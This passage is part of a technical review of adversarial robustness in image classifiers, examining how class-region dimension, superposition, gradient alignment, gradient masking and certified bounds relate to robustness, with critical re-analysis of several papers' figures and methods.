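These are upper bounds, and in the robust networks they appear loose. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the average squared distance from a noise image to an ordinary photograph is only about 450. If a robust network gives one typical photograph of a class a probability above 0.9, the region comes closer to the noise image than the search found.

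### The confidence threshold

Using a fixed threshold of 0.9 across networks assumes that their probabilities are comparable. However, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that adversarially trained networks are significantly less overconfident than standard ones, even on clean images. Activation functions and pooling layers also strongly influenced confidence.

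Halving all of a network's scores doesn't change which class has the highest score for any input, so the decision boundary and the true robust accuracy stay the same. But the probabilities move closer together. If the nine other classes have equal scores, a class reaches a probability of 0.9 when its score exceeds theirs by ln 81, or about 4.4. After the halving, the original difference must be about 8.8. The region where the class has a probability of at least 0.9 therefore shrinks, although the network makes the same decisions, and it may vanish if the scores are small enough.

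Lower confidence also makes the search run longer and moves the samples farther from the noise. This would tend to reduce the participation ratio and increase the distance, as the theory predicts for robust networks, so the threshold alone could produce part of the correlation.

Salvatore and colleagues fix the confidence threshold at 0.9 for CIFAR-10, roughly the networks' average clean accuracy, and at 0.8 for ImageNet. They note that on correctly classified ImageNet images, robust networks have a confidence of 60–70%, whereas standard networks often have 85% or more. At a threshold of 0.8, typical photographs therefore fall inside a standard network's region but outside a robust network's.

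The problem is even clearer in CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared space and compares them by cosine similarity. The group defined its region as all images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a text. Natural images score only about 0.3 for a prompt like "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, so the region leaves out most of the cat photographs that CLIP classifies correctly. A string of random letters gave the same dimension as meaningful descriptions, as expected if the starting noise determines the estimate.

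It is unknown how much of the CIFAR-10 result depends on the confidence threshold. The threshold can't explain all of it, because Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary without a threshold and found the boundary about eight times farther away in a robust network. Two changes would settle the question for dimension. One is to set each network's threshold at its own median confidence on correctly classified test images. The other is to ignore confidence and sample all inputs for which the class has the highest score.

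### An earlier method with the opposite trend

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues estimated the dimension of the same kind of region without computing a participation ratio from samples. Two of the four researchers, Fort and Ganguli, also worked on the 2026 paper.

Their method relies on the fact that two flat subspaces in random positions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, a line meets a plane, but two lines usually miss each other. The group took a random flat slice of input space through a training image of another class and searched it for an input with a high probability for the target class. They then increased the dimension of the slice until the search typically reached a probability of 50%. If this takes d* dimensions, the region's effective dimension is D − d*.

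For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, this dimension was above 3,000 for every class. The group then compared WideResNets of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starting points. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust, which is the opposite of the later finding.

The two papers study different kinds of robustness. Fort and colleagues tested random noise and common corruptions, not attacks, and none of the WideResNets were adversarially trained. Their wider networks had higher-dimensional regions, so width may explain part of the trend. Even so, their result rules out the general claim that lower-dimensional regions make a network more robust to all input changes.

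The papers also give different figures for natural images. Fort and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a participation ratio of 260 for the images in a CIFAR-10 class, while the later paper gives about 10. If 260 were correct, the most robust networks would already match natural images. But the 2022 paper also reports that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, which means the participation ratio can't exceed 98/0.9², or 121. The figure of 260 must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

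### Dimension in input space and in the last layer

The effective dimension in manifold capacity theory describes the activity that a set of natural images evokes in the last layer. The dimension of a perceptual manifold instead describes the set of all inputs that lead the network to a given answer, including inputs that are not natural images.

The dimension of a class's feature manifold and the dimension of the input region assigned to that class can change in opposite directions. If a network gave the same response to every input, its feature manifold would be a single point, with dimension zero, but the inputs producing that response would fill the whole input space. Under neural collapse, the training images of each class come close to sharing a single point in feature space. Judging by the 2026 results, the collapsed standard networks that Su and colleagues attacked should still have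 input regions with a participation ratio near 3,000.

High-dimensional regions are also unavoidable when a network has fewer features than input values. WideResNet-28-10 turns 3,072 input values into 640 features. Around almost any image, there are at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions in which a small change leaves the features the same to first order, regardless of how the network was trained.

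A robust network must also correctly classify the full-dimensional ε-ball around each image, but these balls need not raise the participation ratio much. Random changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value add so little variance that they would raise the natural images' participation ratio only from 10 to about 10.1.

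## Tests of whether the geometry predicts or causes robustness

Most of the measurements so far compare robust networks with standard ones. For example, Paiton and colleagues found a flatter and more distant decision boundary after adversarial training, and Salvatore and colleagues found lower-dimensional class regions in the more robust of 18 networks. Such comparisons show that a geometric property accompanies robustness, but not that it predicts robustness in other networks or makes a network robust.

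To test whether a geometric property predicts robustness, researchers have to fix a rule in advance and apply it to new networks. Testing whether the property causes robustness requires changing it, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the network becomes harder to attack. The distance from an input to the decision boundary doesn't need a causal test, because a network with larger distances is more robust by definition. Capacity, collapse, dimension and the direction of gradients do need one, because adversarial training can change all of them at once and any of them could be a side effect.

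### Predicting performance on new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tested whether GLUE's effective dimension and utility predict how well a network's features work for new classes. They trained ResNets, VGGs and three other types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and optimiser, they tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with three random seeds each. All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images. The group then froze the features and trained a linear probe on them to classify CIFAR-100 images or shrunken ImageNet images.

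Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted the probe's accuracy only weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension and utility, measured only on CIFAR-10 images, predicted it much better across architectures, optimisers and both sets of new classes, and networks with lower values did worse. The proposed explanation is that a network which compresses its ten classes too far discards variation needed to tell new classes apart. This relationship holds only among trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional class manifolds and also perform badly.

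The researchers then applied the finding to 20 ImageNet architectures from the PyTorch software library, each available with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. If one set had both higher effective dimension and higher utility, and both differences exceeded the measurement error, the researchers predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They again measured transfer by the accuracy of a linear probe, on nine datasets that included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

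The results table lists 14 architectures with a clear prediction (the text counts 15). The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper sets this against 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it seems to cover all 20 architectures. Counting from the published accuracies gives a comparison on the same 126 cases, one of which is a tie:

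| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct comparisons out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy, which always means the newer weights | 40 (32%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |

On equal terms, accuracy does even worse than the paper reports. But always choosing the older weights, which requires no measurement, works nearly as well as the geometric rule. The two rules differ on only one architecture, a WideResNet, for which the geometric rule selects the newer weights, and these transfer better on eight of nine datasets. The older and newer weights come from different training recipes, which may have changed both the geometry and the transfer performance.

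The geometric rule also failed for the two largest vision transformers. It was right on one of the nine datasets for one model and four for the other. Other measures, including the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, scored between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs. The evidence supports a link between over-compressed classes and poor transfer, but doesn't show that effective dimension and utility are the best measures of it.

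### Corrupted and attacked images

The pattern did not extend to corrupted images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images with noise, fog, changed brightness and other corruptions. The classes stay the same, so the networks used their own readouts instead of a new probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, but it wasn't reliable for every corruption.

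The outcomes did not include adversarial robustness. An attacked image, like a corrupted one, keeps its original class, and the network's own readout has to classify it. The results on new classes are therefore a poor basis for expecting higher effective dimension and utility to go with robustness to attack. For attacked class manifolds, the evidence from Dapello and colleagues suggests the opposite, since wider manifolds went with lower accuracy, and width grows with dimension.

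The same set of networks could not have answered the question at the usual attack budget of 8/255, because standard networks have a robust accuracy of about zero on CIFAR-10 at that budget, which leaves no differences to predict. A suitable test would measure geometry on clean images in one group of adversarially trained networks, fix a rule for predicting robustness from it, and apply that rule to networks with other architectures and defences. It would also compare the rule with a simple baseline, such as predicting robustness from the training method alone. The correlation across 18 networks isn't such a test, because it wasn't checked on networks other than those used to find it.

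### Training each layer to control the spread of its classes

Causal tests are harder to design because researchers can't set a network's geometry directly. They instead change the loss, the data or the optimiser, which also changes other properties. Curvature regularisation is among the better-tested interventions, and its robustness gains mostly survived AutoAttack. However, the penalty can reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature.

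Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tried to control the separation of classes directly. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, one layer at a time. Each layer had its own loss:

β × (cross-entropy loss) + | d_between / d_within − α |

Here d_between is the average squared distance between the layer's responses to images of different classes, and d_within is that average for images of the same class. The constant α is the target ratio. A fixed random readout supplies the class scores for the cross-entropy term. The group trained each layer and froze it before training the next.

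Although the paper describes this as making classes compact and well separated, the penalty also applies when the ratio is too high. Under neural collapse, d_within approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. In one network, the targets for the three layers were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62. At a ratio of 1, images of different classes are no farther apart than images of the same class, so the second layer hardly separated them. Ordinary training may well produce more compact classes than these targets allow. The comparison with an ordinary network covers accuracy but not this ratio, so it doesn't show which network had more compact classes.

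Ren and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images perturbed with either the fast gradient sign method or Gaussian noise. With both perturbations, their networks were more accurate than a conventionally trained network of the same size, and networks built from deeper layers were more robust. But the training algorithm had changed along with the loss, so the loss alone may not explain the improvement. The comparison also used the best values of α and β for each depth, which favours the new method unless the conventional network was tuned as thoroughly.

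The group's sweep over α and β is a better test of the geometry because the training algorithm stays the same. For the deepest layer, the settings that gave high accuracy under the fast gradient sign method largely matched those that gave high accuracy on clean images. This suggests that some settings produced better classifiers in general, not that a particular ratio protects against attack. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak test because it takes only one step. This matters more for a network with tanh units, whose output barely changes when their input is large, so the gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger step.

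### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested a different geometric cause, superposition. They define a feature as a direction in activity space that represents some property of the input, such as fur. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 100 features, their directions have to overlap, and this overlap is called superposition. It usually does little harm when most features are absent from any one input.

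An attacker can exploit the overlap. If feature i has direction fᵢ and strength aᵢ, it adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the apparent strength of feature j. Suppose that m features each overlap with a target feature by an amount c. A perturbation of length ε, spread evenly over them, changes each by ε/√m and the target by

m · c · ε/√m = εc√m

With 25 features and an overlap of 0.2, the result is ε. Without perturbing the target directly, the attacker changes it as much as if they had used the whole budget on it.

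The toy models compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, calculated from the sum of the squared entries of W. Each represented feature adds about 1 to this sum, so dividing by the 20 hidden units gives the measure. (The paper prints the number of features as the divisor, but the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

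One experiment varied superposition by training 30 models on data in which between 100% and 10% of the features were present at a time. Sparser data led to more superposition. The main attack was a single gradient step with an L2 length of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models arranged features in pairs with opposite directions. With an attack calculated directly from the model's weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

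This intervention changed the data as well as the geometry. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLU units and so give an attacker fewer ways to change the output. The experiment also defines vulnerability as a larger reconstruction error. The models have no classes or decision boundary, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show how much that mechanism contributes to misclassification.

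They also tested the opposite direction, from robustness to superposition, by training toy models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. The data distribution was the same for both models, so this is the cleaner of the two experiments.

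However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. If that amount alone determined robustness, both kinds of model would follow the same curve. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the pattern of overlaps matters too. Adversarial training may also increase robustness in ways unrelated to overlap.

### Superposition in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real image classifier, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition in one. They compared ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet in the standard way with ResNet18 models adversarially trained on ImageNet at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5.

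Superposition can't be measured directly in a network whose true features are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large set. With 8, 16 or 32 active features allowed, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust versions of the network. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

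Alternatively, the robust networks' activity may vary in fewer directions. Such activity is easier to reconstruct from a few features whether or not the features overlap. The researchers standardised each network's activity before training the autoencoders, but this doesn't remove correlations between units. Comparing the autoencoders' errors with the participation ratio of the same activity would help separate the two explanations.

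Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features than clean images did, about 10% more after the first layer and two to four times as many after the third block. That fits an attack that disturbs many overlapping features at once. But the autoencoders may activate extra features for any unfamiliar input, and testing random noise of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies this mechanism, using toy models and public datasets.

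### Aligning gradients with the data

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that adversarial training with L2 attacks made networks' gradients more aligned with the directions in which natural data vary. In a standard network, this alignment rose early in training and then declined as the network fitted its labels more closely.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, give a detailed account of the reverse experiment, which forces the alignment as Geyer and colleagues did in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*. Bell and colleagues first projected MNIST images onto 28 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, so that they knew exactly which subspace the data occupied. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

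‖∇‖ / ‖P∇‖

where ∇ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, and P projects it onto the data's subspace. The ratio is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within the subspace and grows as the gradient turns away from it.

Bell and colleagues compared four networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,568 units: one with ordinary training, one with the penalty, one with adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and one with both. The penalty slightly increased accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and adversarial training increased it much more. They say the penalty's improvement against PGD was too small to call the networks trained with it robust.

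The network with the penalty had slightly better aligned gradients than the adversarially trained network but was much less robust. Alignment therefore can't account for most of the robustness that adversarial training provides in this setting.

This may be because the penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, whereas the first-order distance to the boundary depends on length. Suppose a gradient has length 20, with a component of length 5 inside the data's subspace. Removing the component outside the subspace would shorten the gradient to 5 and quadruple the distance at a fixed score gap. But a network could also lower the penalty to 1 by rotating the whole gradient into the subspace without shortening it, which would leave the distance unchanged.

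Alignment also partly overlaps with robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that having gradients that lie along the data manifold is equivalent to being robust to changes that leave it. To first order, this follows from the definition of a gradient, since a small step in a direction where the gradient has no component doesn't change the output. The penalty therefore trains one kind of robustness directly, but how far this protects against attacks in general remains an open question.

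Much of an ordinary attack lies outside the main directions of variation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the top principal components contributed very little to adversarial perturbations, while the middle components individually contributed the most. But discarding the smaller components also loses information. In the paper by Bell and colleagues, a baseline network reached 92% accuracy on the projected MNIST images, whereas smaller networks reached over 97% on the originals.

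### Longer training and second-order optimisers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes vulnerability to low-variance directions that a network learns too slowly. The loss curves more sharply along weights for high-variance features than along weights for low-variance ones. Gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it makes slow progress in the flatter ones.

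The 2024 draft, by Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, works this out for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. If σ_high and σ_low are the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature, the number of steps needed for the low-variance weights grows in proportion to

(σ_high / σ_low)²

With standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, this factor is 10,000. If the classes overlap in the high-variance features, the loss first falls quickly to a level set by the overlap, and any further fall depends on the slow weights.

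The theory also offers an explanation for adversarial training. Perturbing the inputs adds variance in every direction. If this raised σ_low from 0.01 to 0.1 in this example, the factor would drop from 10,000 to 100, and the network would learn the low-variance features much sooner.

According to the theory, standard training should produce robust networks if it continues long enough, and a second-order optimiser should get there faster because it adjusts the step to the curvature in each direction. Haldar and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks, training for up to 1,000 epochs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With an approximate second-order method, accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3 reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 was about 60% after 4,000 epochs with Adam, a first-order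 optimiser.

The CIFAR-10 figure would be remarkable if it held up, because it is well above the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But PGD was the only attack, and it can fail on networks like these. With two classes, the gradient that PGD follows is the gradient of the score gap F multiplied by the probability of the wrong class,

p = 1 / (1 + e^F)

In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 once its logit exceeds the next highest by more than about 17, and the attack then loses the part of the gradient that would lower that logit. Above a gap of about 104, the other classes' probabilities round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

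The training loss in these experiments was near zero after about ten epochs. Further training can increase the scores without moving the boundary, which would make PGD less effective and the classifier appear more robust. AutoAttack reduces this problem by including a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and an attack that needs no gradients. Some of the gain may still be real, since other experiments have also found robustness to PGD late in training.

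Longer training did not improve robustness in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity during training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the margins these networks learn. Normalisation may also keep PGD effective by limiting how much the scores grow. Running AutoAttack on networks with and without batch normalisation would test these explanations.

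Even if the gains are real, the intervention changed the optimiser and the training time, not the geometry itself. The link through low-variance directions comes from theory for linear networks. Testing it in the image classifiers would require measuring how far the boundary turns away from those directions as training continues, and whether robustness rises at the same time.

### Adding input dimensions

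The last intervention changes the input space. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove for two-layer ReLU networks that a larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the input space makes a network more vulnerable without harming its ordinary performance. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, widened this gap by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Their main experiment enlarged each image from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160 pixels, 96% of which were constant.

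They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and attacked all the pixels with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In another test, they reset the added pixels to their constant value after the attack. BIM in the table is the basic iterative method, an attack similar to PGD. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | BIM, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
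| Original images | 90.47 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Added pixels | 95.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Added pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63 | 88.11 | 60.02 | 86.25 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the network gains accuracy by forming sharp boundaries along the added dimensions, which make it vulnerable. But the original network's accuracy was already almost zero under every attack, so the experiment can't show a loss of robustness. Showing one would require smaller attack budgets or a measurement of the distance to the boundary.

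The effect of resetting the added pixels can also be explained more simply by how many there are. To first order, each pixel contributes to an L∞ attack in proportion to the size of its gradient, so the added pixels would account for 96% of the attack's effect even if their average gradient were the same size as that of the original pixels. The fact that resetting them removes most of the effect therefore doesn't prove that the loss is especially steep along them.

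The accuracy gain may come from processing the images on a larger grid rather than from the added dimensions themselves. The network's first layer halves the resolution, leaving 16 × 16 positions for an original image and 80 × 80 for an enlarged one. The larger grid lets the network process fine detail in more places. The ResNet-18 in the curvature experiments reached 94.9% clean accuracy without added pixels.

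The high accuracies after resetting also don't measure robustness. The attacks didn't account for the reset and mostly changed pixels that it restored. BIM, with half as many steps as PGD, gave the lowest accuracy, 60.02%, which is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than AutoAttack's 86.25%. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels and probably lower the accuracy much further. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an attacker who ignores the reset, and they present the reset as a diagnostic tool, not a defence.

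Their own variations show that an attack can succeed through the original pixels alone, so the vulnerability in these networks was not confined to the added dimensions. When the enlargement factor was 2, matching the first layer's step of two pixels, the network reached 95.13% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% after the reset. With a factor of 3 and a step of three pixels, and with a factor of 4 and a step of four, accuracy after the reset was at most 0.01%. Accuracy on clean images was just as high in these networks.

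## Sources of error when robust and standard networks are compared

A geometric difference between a robust and a standard network may come from the attack, the sample of images or the scale of the features rather than from robustness. More careful measurement removes some of these errors, but others arise because the measures leave information out.

### Same activity, different robustness, and the reverse

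Suppose two networks each have one input value and one feature, and predict the class from the feature's sign. The test set has one input from each class, at −1 and +1. In network A the feature equals the input, so it changes sign only at 0. In network B the feature has the same values at both test inputs, but it dips below zero between 0.90 and 0.95.

Measures of activity on clean inputs, such as capacity or neural collapse, can't distinguish these networks. But an attacker who can change an input by up to 0.1 can move the second input from +1 to 0.93, where only B misclassifies it. Robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B. More clean inputs would reveal the dip only if some of them fell inside it, and natural images are a very sparse sample of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

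Two networks can also compute exactly the same function and have different geometry. Suppose a class has two points in feature space, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the readout weights for its score are 1 and 0.2. The scores are then 3.2 and 2.8. Multiplying the second feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten moves the points to (3, 10) and (3, −10) but leaves the scores unchanged. If the same change applies to every class's weights, all predictions and adversarial perturbations also stay the same.

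The class's measured spread, relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, rises from 0.33 to 3.3. According to mean-field theory, the capacity for classes of this shape falls from 1.42 to 0.76. Stretching the first feature instead would reduce the relative spread to 0.033 and raise capacity to 1.92.

Relative measures like the effective radius don't change if all features grow by the same factor, but they can change if only one does. In a ReLU network, scaling the weights that lead into one unit is enough to cause this. Weight decay and normalisation layers influence the scale of each feature after training, so two training recipes could produce different radii for reasons unrelated to robustness. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over all the images removes these differences in scale.

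### Gradient masking

A cloud of attacked images contains only the perturbations that the attack found. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether a misclassified input exists near an image from whether a given attack reaches it. If the attack fails to reach it, the activity for attacked images may stay close to the clean activity. The non-robust network then appears to have the small exemplar manifolds, compact class manifolds and distant boundary of a robust one.

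A network can seem more robust than it is, usually because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients don't lead an attacker to its adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which a defence can cause this. The gradient may be missing or wrong, for example because of rounding or a step that has no derivative. It may be random because the network is random, or it may vanish or explode during a very long computation. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients.

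Several patterns suggest masking, according to Athalye and colleagues:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps
- an attack that can't use gradients succeeds more often than one that can
- accuracy doesn't fall to zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

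A network can pass these checks without having useful gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample among networks that inject noise. Dapello and colleagues also used noisy networks in the 2021 capacity study. They checked that accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attack grew and that more steps generally made the attack stronger, and they found no significant effect from using more than eight gradient samples per step. These are good signs, but they aren't conclusive because the checklist can fail for noisy networks.

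### Why noisy networks need averaged gradients

In a noisy network, each gradient is the sum of a useful part and a random part. Suppose one entry of the gradient has a mean of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single sample has the correct sign only 63% of the time. The average of eight samples has the correct sign 83% of the time, and the average of a hundred almost always does. An attacker who uses one sample per step therefore moves many pixels in the wrong direction, and the network looks more robust than it is.

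Taking many small steps partly compensates for the noise, because the errors of successive steps tend to cancel, but a single-step attack lacks this benefit. Dapello and colleagues built their exemplar manifolds from single steps without averaging, so for the noisy networks those perturbations may have been closer to random ones than to real attacks. They explained that they did not average because the geometric experiments made no claim about worst-case robust accuracy. That is fair, but it limits what we can learn about attacks from the exemplar manifolds of these networks.

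Randomness in a defence can also hide the shape of the loss surface. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence with random preprocessing, had a loss surface full of spikes. When *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. Curvature measured on the original surface would have reflected mainly the noise.

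### Masking that depends on the training run

Masking can also appear by accident in a network without noise. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in random seed. The table shows the accuracy of two of them. Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients.

| Test | First network | Second network |
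|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The second network is more robust than the first when measured with PGD, but only about half as robust when measured with AutoAttack. A geometric study that built its clouds with PGD could easily make the second network's representation look more stable than the first's.

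These runs used β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. Seven of ten runs at these settings were masked. With β = 1, all ten were masked at every batch size and learning rate they tried, whereas with β = 6 no more than one in ten was. The TRADES networks that stayed robust without neural collapse were trained with β = 6, so masking is a less likely explanation for that result.

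The same study checks whether an attack has converged. At the attacked image x + δₖ, let g be the gradient of the loss. For an L∞ budget, the check calculates how much more the loss could rise, to first order, if the attacker could still move anywhere within the budget:

ε‖g‖₁ − δₖ · g

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A large result means the attack stopped before reaching even a local maximum. A result near zero is less informative, because it also occurs when the gradient has vanished.

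### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack addresses two weaknesses of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its loss. Its version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point so far. It runs once with the usual cross-entropy loss and again with a loss based on a ratio of score differences:

−(f_y − largest other score) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

where f_y is the score of the correct class, and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In practice AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.

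*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that the scale of a classifier's scores can strongly affect an attack's success. For one CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, made PGD far more successful. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the ratio loss. Combining the ratio loss with an adaptive step size reduced the average to 48.53%.

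Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the nearest boundary point instead of the highest loss, and Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help.

Even so, AutoAttack was proposed only as a minimal test. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses defences that add spare output classes. AutoAttack pushes an image into a spare class, which counts as a success but does not harm the defence, so the measured accuracy is too high. Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence.

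*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses another, more basic reason why attacks that raise a loss can fail: a higher loss doesn't always mean a mistake. Suppose there are three classes. For one perturbed image, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so it classifies the image correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 1.08. For another, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first image and misses the error.

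### Upper and lower bounds on the distance

A search can only overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. A better search than Paiton and colleagues' might therefore find shorter distances for both networks. That would still support their finding that the standard network's boundary is close, but it could weaken their finding that the robust network's boundary is far away.

Attacks that search for the nearest adversarial example can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi (2023), *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured this error on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the exact distance can be computed. The smallest distance found by a pool of seven attacks was only 2.04% to 4.65% too large on average. Nobody can repeat the test on a large network, though. The same paper proves that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard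 in the worst case, so no efficient exact method is known.

A single attack may do much worse than a pool of attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same query limit. Very few came close to the best distances the whole collection achieved. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and five contained programming errors. Keeping the smallest distance for each image over several attacks is therefore an easy improvement, and it can't make the bound worse.

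A lower bound requires certification, a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the predicted class. Some methods track the range of values that each layer can produce when the input varies by up to that size. These methods apply to the network itself, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a critique of certified defences, that such methods need a great deal of computation and typically require special training.

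Randomised smoothing works with any network. It replaces the network by a new classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. Suppose the network gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

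R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability is available, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof considers the worst network that is consistent with p. This turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the image by δ lowers its probability for the top class from p to

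Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then about 0.62. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5.

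These radii belong to the smoothed classifier, and the original network's boundary may be much closer to the image. The radii also give very little information about the boundary's shape. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the bound depends on the network only through its average response to the noisy copies of the image, so networks with quite different boundaries can receive the same radius. The noisy networks of Dapello and colleagues have no guaranteed radius, because they respond to a single noisy presentation and their output isn't decided by a vote over many.

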